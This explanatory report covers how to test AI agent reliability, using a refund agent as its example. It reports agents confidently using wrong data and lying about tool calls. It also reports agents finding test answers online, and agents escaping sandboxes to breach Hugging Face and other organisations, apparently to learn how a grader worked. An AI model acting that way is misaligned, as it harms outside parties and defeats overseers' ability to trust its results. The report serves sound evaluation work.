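Most of the faults were also easy to notice, as when a tool times out and returns an error message. An agent gets no such sign when a tool returns an old price or the wrong order. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two kinds of fault in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks. Each faulty trial contained a single timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter or plausible but wrong value.

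Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error and 59% of those with a wrong value. They reported problems in 27% of comparable trials with no injected fault, so some of the 59% may have been false alarms. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. The three reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their counterparts from the same companies but changed their plans more often, and both groups recovered about equally well.

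Kraishan's study also shows why a fault test needs repeated runs without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value ended in the same state as the fault-free run about as often. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 40%. Without the repeated fault-free runs, a tester would have blamed the faults for differences that occur anyway.

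Newer studies also find that agents often accept bad data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with injected faults, using real files and databases. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs ended in a correct recovery and 6% to 26% ended in a confident but false answer. A separate monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tools' output reduced the false answers from 17% to 11%. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faults such as a value a week out of date. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the worst passed 77. In most failures, the agent again used wrong data confidently.

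These studies used different tasks and faults, so their failure rates are not comparable with Princeton's. Together they are good evidence that a high score on timeouts is a poor predictor of how well an agent handles wrong data, so the shop should test both. If the order tool returns a price of $24 for the $42 kettle, the refund will go through without an error message, and only a comparison with another record, such as the payment, would reveal the mistake.

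### Rewording and faults together

The Princeton tests change one condition at a time. In production, a customer may write a confusing message on the same day that the payment service is slow. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposes measuring the combinations. The result is a "reliability surface",

*R*(*k*, ε, λ),

which is the average probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task when the tester rewords the request with intensity ε and injects faults with intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, the changes include synonyms and different date formats. At ε = 0.2, they also include irrelevant details and customers who correct themselves midway. At λ = 0.2, about one tool call in six fails or returns altered data. As in τ-bench, only the final state of the database counts.

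Gupta tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 invented tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight. Each model ran in both ReAct, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures. Gupta ran each combination twice and added an extra experiment on types of fault, for a total of 1,280 runs.

Gemini's success rate fell 8.8 percentage points, from 96.9% (155 of 160 episodes) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) at ε = 0.2. Each task accounts for eight episodes, so two tasks that always failed after rewording would more than explain the drop. GPT-4o's rate fell by about six points.

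The extra experiment tested one type of fault at a time. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of episodes with rate limits, 96.25% with mixed faults and 98.75% with timeouts. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and reports that agents sometimes gave up instead of trying again later. That explanation is plausible, and a company could easily test for it. But each figure comes from 80 episodes, so rate limits and mixed faults differ by only two episodes, which could be chance.

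The combined effect of rewording and faults, which is the main reason to measure a surface, remains uncertain. The paper reports 84.0% success for Gemini with both, but that figure is impossible with the 80 episodes run under those conditions, since 67 successes would be 83.8% and 68 would be 85.0%.

Gupta's tests show that the method works and that rewording can hurt agents that do well on clean requests, but two models are too few to show how much a typical agent would lose. On the Princeton tracker, prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, and two models could fall anywhere in that range. Both of Gupta's models are several generations old. He advises expecting 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but this advice has little support because none of the tests took place in production.

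### The agent's confidence in its own work

If an agent could predict when it was likely to fail, the shop could let it handle the easy requests and send the doubtful ones to an employee. Two properties of its stated confidence matter. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

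To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines both properties and equals

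1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose three agents each handle 80 of 100 requests correctly:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every request | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 100% on every request | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 60% when right, 50% when wrong | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

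The first agent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the shop find the 20 failures, a limitation that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out. The third agent's percentages are wrong, but the shop could catch every mistake by sending every request below 55% to an employee. The first agent still gets the best Brier score of the three. The Princeton study uses the Brier score for predictability in its overall score.

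In the Princeton results, newer models were clearly better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which got 80% of its tasks right, scores 0.80 for calibration, 0.54 for discrimination and 0.81 on the Brier score. Its scores follow almost the same pattern as those of the second agent in the table, which is always certain.

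Even the improvement on τ-bench has little practical value so far. If the agents had declined the tasks they were least confident about, most would have been no more accurate on the rest than if they had declined tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have done modestly better.

Other studies disagree about whether agents are overconfident or underconfident. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate. So a company can't apply the same correction to every agent's stated confidence.

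The evidence on discrimination is mixed too. None of the agents in the study by Nadgir and colleagues seemed to beat guessing at telling their successes from their failures. Their confidence fell when they met more tool errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether they succeeded. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found confidence too high but still useful for ranking. These results cover different agents, tasks and ways of asking for confidence, so the shop would have to check the ranking on its own requests before relying on it.

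It may also matter when the agent is asked how confident it is. The Princeton researchers asked after the task, because users of commercial models can do this without access to the model's internals. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better, even though the agent had less information, but the differences were not always statistically significant. An estimate made beforehand would also let the shop pass a doubtful request to an employee before the agent did anything.

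### Safety and the severity of failures

On τ-bench, the judge model looks for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and customers who talk the agent out of a policy. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with a violation, the researchers take the worst one and give it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights. The combined safety score is

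1 − (probability of a violation × average severity).

The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, and serious violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that an average cannot hide rare disasters. They treat safety as a constraint instead, so good scores elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can also hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the worst category of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks.

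The weights make this worse because the most severe violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, while in the shop's database example the severe failure cost 5,000 times as much as the ordinary one. The scale also underweights exposures of personal data, which the judge's instructions class as high severity but the conversion to weights counts as medium. A company would do better to count severe violations separately and use its own estimates of cost.

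It would also need a judge that it trusts. Here, GPT-4o judges whether newer models followed the airline's rules, although it failed most of τ-bench's airline tasks itself in 2024. Its judgments may still be right, because spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding one, but the researchers did not validate them against human ratings and list this as future work. A public review of an earlier version on PREreview, a site for open peer review, raises the same objection.

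*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds two for systems that act on the world: whether people can recover from the system's mistakes and whether they can control it. None of the twelve metrics covers either. A wrong refund to a store account, which the shop can cancel, would count the same in those metrics as one to a closed bank account.

### The overall score and the trend

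The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not automatically make agents reliable.

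The data support a weaker version of this claim. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, overall reliability and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.9, so the more accurate agents are generally more reliable. Some of this correlation comes from the Brier score, because an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The PREreview author had asked whether the metrics overlap in this way.

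The two scales are also hard to compare. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even a poor agent scores high on reliability because it fails consistently and because faults and rewording can't reduce its accuracy much. The reliability line is therefore flatter partly because of how the researchers built the score. The finding that outcome consistency and discrimination have improved little does not depend on this averaged score and is more useful to a company.

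Equal weights are hard to defend for any particular agent. The shop, for example, cares more about a refund that depends on how the request is worded than about a cost that varies by a third. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses many of the same metrics but keeps them separate, and recommends that companies set a minimum for each before the runs begin.

The results also come from one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one could change them a great deal. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed 95% of tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold and 51% with another called CORE-Agent. They measured accuracy, but with a gap that large, consistency and robustness would probably differ too. A company should use the Princeton scores to help decide what to test, then measure its own agent with its own scaffold.

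Small improvements are easy to miss in such tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that a tester needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain in accuracy and 36 for a 1-point gain. In a test with 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four points of accuracy.

In late November 2026, the tracker still had no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. Other benchmarks suggest at least one newer model is more consistent. *CausalDS* (2026) ran three models ten times on 45 data-analysis tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, pass@k and pass^k stayed close as the number of attempts grew, so it mostly solved the same tasks each time. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6, the two measures were far apart by five attempts.

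However, the improvement is uneven. Astra's worst answers in CausalDS got much worse over repeated attempts when the task was to estimate a range instead of a single number. In DMAIC-Bench, where agents decide whether an analysis should go ahead, change course or stop, Astra was steady on the "stop" cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was also steadier on those than on the "go" cases, while GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on the "go" cases. In one category, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts.

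## Sandbox tests with simulated users, tools and graders

Measures such as pass^k, outcome consistency and prompt robustness usually come from runs in a sandbox. A mistake in the sandbox can therefore change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. A sandbox for the shop's refund agent would have five parts:

| Part | What the shop puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Invented customers, orders and dates, and a returns policy | The facts of each case |
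| Tools | Copies of the order, policy and payment tools | Results, and changes to the test records |
| Simulated customer | A second model with a goal and some background | Messages to the agent |
| Grader | The final records, the conversation and the expected result | A pass, a fail or a score |
| Boundary | Limits on networks, accounts and passwords | Nothing, if it works |

### What a sandbox does well

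The shop can restore every record after each run, so any difference between runs of the same case must come from the agent or the simulated customer.

In a sandbox, the shop can test how the agent handles dangerous situations with almost no loss. A simulated customer can paste in an email that tells the agent to refund a stranger, or the shop can give the agent a tool that deletes a month of orders. If the agent makes the wrong choice, the shop resets the records. The same mistake in the live database could cost $50,000.

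A sandbox also allows exact comparisons between versions, because both can be tested on the same cases. Suppose the old version of the agent passes 170 of 200 cases and the new one passes 176. If each had handled a different set of 200 customers, a gap of three percentage points could easily be luck. With the same 200 cases, the shop may find that only eight results changed, seven for the better and one for the worse. If the new version were no better, a split that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. The shop should still repeat each case several times before it trusts the difference.

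### Starting state and tools

The people who build a sandbox have to invent its records, and they make mistakes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In one task, a flight had different dates in the reservation and in the flight database. In two others, the expected solution was to cancel a reservation whose date had already passed. One tool was also broken, so upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. Errors like these can make an agent fail a task even if it does everything right.

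Test data can also be too tidy to show how agents handle inconsistencies. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated computer-parts retailer built by their company, Surge AI. One customer asks about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database lists as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. After getting an empty result, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched by product name instead. If the spellings had matched, the test would not have revealed this difference between the models.

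These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle the mismatch. The example is still a good reason to copy the real database's faults into the test database. Records that look invented may also let a model recognise that it is being tested.

Missing tools also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Transluce, which raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the sandbox lacked. Simulated tools more often inflate scores, because they respond instantly and never return stale data. Testers can correct this by injecting faults or building the simulated tools from production records.

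The tools that change records need the most care. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined where agents went wrong on τ-bench and found that, on the airline tasks, each additional mistake in an action that changes records cut the odds of success by up to 92%. A cut that large would lower an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) to about 24%. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, because τ-bench grades the final records and a wrong change usually means a fail. Even so, the shop's test payment tool should apply the same $100 cap and checks as the real one. Otherwise the agent may fail in the sandbox by paying refunds that the real tool would reject, or pass by relying on checks that the real tool does not make.

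### The simulated customer

The model playing the customer follows instructions such as "you want to return an air purifier and you don't remember the order number", and its messages determine what the agent learns and when. Two studies have compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 of the benchmark's tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the tools and grader stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the customer or from chance.

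The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching at most 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism.

The agent may have found simulated customers easier because they sent fewer very short messages and were more polite. In the transcripts, about 29% of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. In the air purifier task, GPT-4o answered each question in full sentences and finished in three turns. The person typed fragments such as a name and a postcode, was unsure which order it was, and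 took eight turns.

The researchers combined these differences into an index of likeness from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four behavioural scores cover style and how customers release information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, and the sixth compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

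The fifth score is more useful than the index to a company choosing a simulator, because the index counts punctuation and politeness alongside success rates. The researchers calculated the fifth score by sorting the tasks by difficulty and measuring the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers at each level. The average gap was about 12 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 10 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o scored only 71.2 on the index. Different groups of people differed from one another by about 8 points, so the gap for the better simulators was not much larger than the gap between human groups by this measure.

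In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tried to make one simulator behave more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Its human-likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched to a newer simulator between two releases could mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

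They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in 18 of the retail tasks. They had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks with no simulated successes and 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%. Simulation therefore seemed to underestimate the agent on hard tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones.

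| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks that people tried | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50% on the same tasks |

The studies found that the result depends on who plays the customer and that simulated customers are too polite. Simulation also overstated the agent's performance on average, though by only about five points in the smaller study. The 50% in the table results from the choice of tasks, because the six levels are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%.

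The two studies differ on whether the error is always in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues report higher success overall with most simulators, but their measure of the gap ignores its direction, so it can't confirm or rule out an underestimate on hard tasks. The underestimate that Seshadri and colleagues found results partly from their method. They put a task in the hardest group if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, so the success rate with human users could only equal or exceed the simulated one. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time, and would then seem to do better with human users. The overestimate on moderate tasks does not have this problem, but it comes from only three tasks.

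Neither study observed real customers. Participants followed an instruction sheet, and a person who misreads the sheet or forgets one of its requests can make the agent fail. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of these failures would not happen in a shop, where customers know what they want, but others would, such as those caused by a customer giving the wrong order number. Zhou and colleagues used a model to filter out careless role-playing, which probably raised the agent's success rate with people and made the gap between people and simulators look smaller.

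The average can also hide differences between groups of customers. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, it was almost 19 percentage points. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. If one model played every customer in the sandbox, the shop would not find out that its agent serves some customers worse.

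Simulated customers are still the only practical way to run thousands of conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. When a shop chooses between two versions, the ranking matters more than the exact rate. A simulator that adds ten points to both versions leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that favours the version that asks fewer questions could lead the shop to release the wrong one.

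### The grader

The grader determines whether the agent passed. τ-bench checks the final database and the agent's messages, while other sandboxes run automated tests on code or have a second model apply a rubric. All of these methods can fail correct work or pass incorrect work.

Two audits found that τ-bench often failed agents wrongly. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon flagged 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks gives the same number. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25. In nine of these, the expected solution conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Only 20 tasks appear on both lists, so the auditors disagreed about nine of the 50.

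When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they had judged flawed, the average pass^5 of the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of under 2% on the flawed tasks, so about half the benchmark was measuring almost nothing. The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, because the audit looked for tasks that agents failed unfairly but not for tasks they passed unfairly. It began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and its marking scheme considered only failed runs.

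Broken tasks distort the various measures of reliability in different ways. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 26 sound tasks and always fails the other 24 because their answer keys are wrong:

| | All 50 tasks | The 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 42% | 80% |
| Pass^5 | 17% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The broken tasks halve the success rate and pass^5 but nearly double the consistency score, because failing a task every time counts as perfect consistency. A shop that used all 50 tasks would mistake a fairly capable but erratic agent for a weak but predictable one.

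Unfair passes are just as easy to find. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because in many of them the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the original one. That was slightly better than GPT-4o's average in 2024. Its pass^k is also 38% for any number of attempts, so by this measure it is more dependable than many real agents. It passed only 6% of the retail tasks, where most requests are legitimate.

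An agent can also leave the database in the correct final state without following the required procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that between 27% and 78% of the successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench involved violations that the benchmark's grader had missed. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper used GPT-5 to judge many of the finer points, including in GPT-5's own conversations. The shop can use the log of tool calls to check some procedures without a judge, such as whether the identity check came before the refund.

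A plain "fail" also doesn't show how bad the failure was. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists mistakes that researchers found by searching airline agents' logs with automated tools. One agent refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method of a customer with a $1,000 budget. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often customers talked an agent into breaking the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers succeeded about four times as often with GPT-4 Turbo. That difference would matter more than the similar pass^5 to a shop whose customers will argue about refunds.

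Customers should not do the grading instead. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the people playing the customers rated 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's grading as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from bad answer keys, but a refund policy should also produce some, because customers are satisfied when they get a refund against the rules and may not be when the agent correctly refuses one. The shop needs both the customers' ratings and the grader's results, and should keep them separate.

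Some sets of tasks need much more checking than others. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) audited 168 benchmarks automatically and found no major problems in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, but flagged 77 of 225 programming tasks in another benchmark. When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the airline tasks, the models caught more than 90% of the flawed tasks, but between a quarter and a third of the tasks they flagged were sound. Automated audits are therefore useful for drawing up a list of suspect tasks for a person to check.

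People find errors that automated checks miss. Before releasing *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), in which simulated customers express emotions such as frustration, the researchers replayed the reference solution to each task to confirm that it worked. They also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. Finally, a person completed some of the tasks that every model had failed on every attempt, showing that those tasks were possible.

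The shop can do the same on a smaller scale. An employee solves each test case with the agent's tools, and the developers run an agent that does nothing to see which cases it passes. Someone then reads the logs from the cases the real agent always fails and from a sample of those it passes. For a few hundred cases this might take a week or two, and most of the cases remain useful for later versions.

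Graders that are themselves language models also need to be checked for agreement with people. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban also proposes that faults in the tasks, the simulated users and the grader multiply. If these parts preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of what a test should measure, the final score preserves at most 42%. He presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and the numbers are hard to interpret because errors can also cancel out. An easy simulated customer raises the score and a faulty answer key lowers it, so a sandbox with both may produce roughly the right success rate by accident. Fixing only one of them would then make the rate less accurate.

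### The boundary

The sandbox boundary should prevent the agent from affecting outside systems and from reaching the answers to the test. It consists of ordinary security measures, such as network rules, separate accounts and passwords that work only in the test system. When these fail, there may be no sign of it in the test.

If an agent finds the answers to a test instead of working them out, its score will be too high. In the logs behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was supposed to reproduce a piece of research but instead found the result in a copy of the benchmark on the web. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents that found the solutions to their challenges on blogs, and coding agents that found the finished repair in the project's version history. The same could happen in the shop's sandbox if the agent can read the folder with the expected refunds.

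If an agent's actions reach outside the sandbox, they can harm other people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test's grader worked.

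Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, dating back to April. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with internet access, or about 8%. Unsanctioned actions include more than break-ins, so the 8% figure is not an estimate of how often agents attack outside systems.

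If a sandbox leaks, the agent can affect real systems without the safeguards of a live trial. A canary release limits what the agent can do and has a rollback ready, whereas sandbox testers often remove limits to see what the agent is capable of, set it hostile tasks and run many copies at once. They also have little reason to monitor outside systems, because they expect no effects there. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

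These were tests of powerful models, several of them on offensive cybersecurity tasks, and a refund agent is much less likely to attack anyone. A more likely problem is that a shop leaves a real password in the test settings and a simulated customer gets a real refund. The shop can guard against this by giving the sandbox credentials that the live payment system rejects, so that a mistake in the network rules can't move money by itself. Before the agent runs, an employee should try to reach the live database and payment service from inside the sandbox. An alarm on the live systems should also stop the test if they receive any request from the sandbox.

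Cutting off the internet is safer still, but it rules out realistic tests of agents that need to search the web or contact suppliers. Saved copies of web pages can replace some of that access. If the agent needs the real internet, the shop should run the test like a live trial, with few copies of the agent, tight permissions and a person watching who can stop it.

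## Replaying production traffic on a candidate model

A company can replay production traffic by taking past conversations, removing the old agent's reply and having the candidate write a new one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method at OpenAI to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release. Most of their data come from ordinary chats, but they also ran a smaller experiment with coding agents.

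### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps. For the shop's refund agent, they would look like this:

1. The shop picks customer messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
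4. The shop adds anything important to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for each item. The grader counts how often each misbehaviour occurs, and that rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts again, this time on the candidate's real conversations.

The shop has to freeze the grader's instructions because a change in the grader could look like a change in the agent. But if the same grader misses half of all wrong refunds both times, the forecast and the later count will agree at half the true rate. The last step therefore tests only the simulation, so the shop still has to compare the grader's results with human judgments.

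The audit is also hard to check, because nobody knows what it failed to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a partial check of a monitor for coding agents. The testers took transcripts people had labelled as serious misbehaviour and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still flagged 95% of these cases above the mildest level, but rated fewer than half as serious. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated serious, so they could have missed much of a new kind of misbehaviour.

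Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 involved GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each involved GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool call.

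The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out Enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments, and requests from other companies' software, so the results don't directly cover agents like the shop's.

The researchers calculated the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

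### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a collection of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The collection covers only nine of the 20 behaviours. In the 13 cases where both methods apply and the rate changed enough, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts seven times (54%).

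The gap in accuracy between the simulation and the challenging prompts is smaller than it looks, because three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. Still, a test that every model passes gives no warning of a change, and the rate of extremist content in production rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

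These figures also cover only behaviours that turned out to change. A company can't know before release which ones will, so it needs to know how often a predicted change is real. The paper's rounded rates for prohibited content allow a rough estimate. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases. It got the direction right in ten, and the real change was at least that large in seven.

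The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would lead to a forecast of about 15 or 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better or worse than that, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
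|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 21 times too low. It implied that the behaviour would almost disappear compared with GPT-5.2, but its rate tripled.

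The simulation did not predict rates significantly better than assuming they would all stay the same as for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The test scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases, so common behaviours get the most weight. The loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the large gain on lying about tools, and without fabricated facts the simulation would have scored better overall. Because the result depends so heavily on one behaviour, it is weak evidence for or against the method.

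Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes a prediction of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that prediction in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 other cases. This difference is partly inevitable, because a prediction of no change must be inaccurate when the change is large.

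For six of nine behaviours, the simulation also estimated rates more accurately than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

The evidence for the audit is encouraging but limited to one retrospective test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers audited a simulated release of that model, they found that the audit would have detected the behaviour before release. The behaviour was fairly common, and it was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in this traffic.

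### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users ask for different things, or because the simulation differs from production, for example in how its tools respond. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations after its release.

The first replay ran GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. The model and the requests were the same as in production, so any difference in the rate of misbehaviour had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. The second replay ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays used the same environment, so a difference between them had to come from the traffic.

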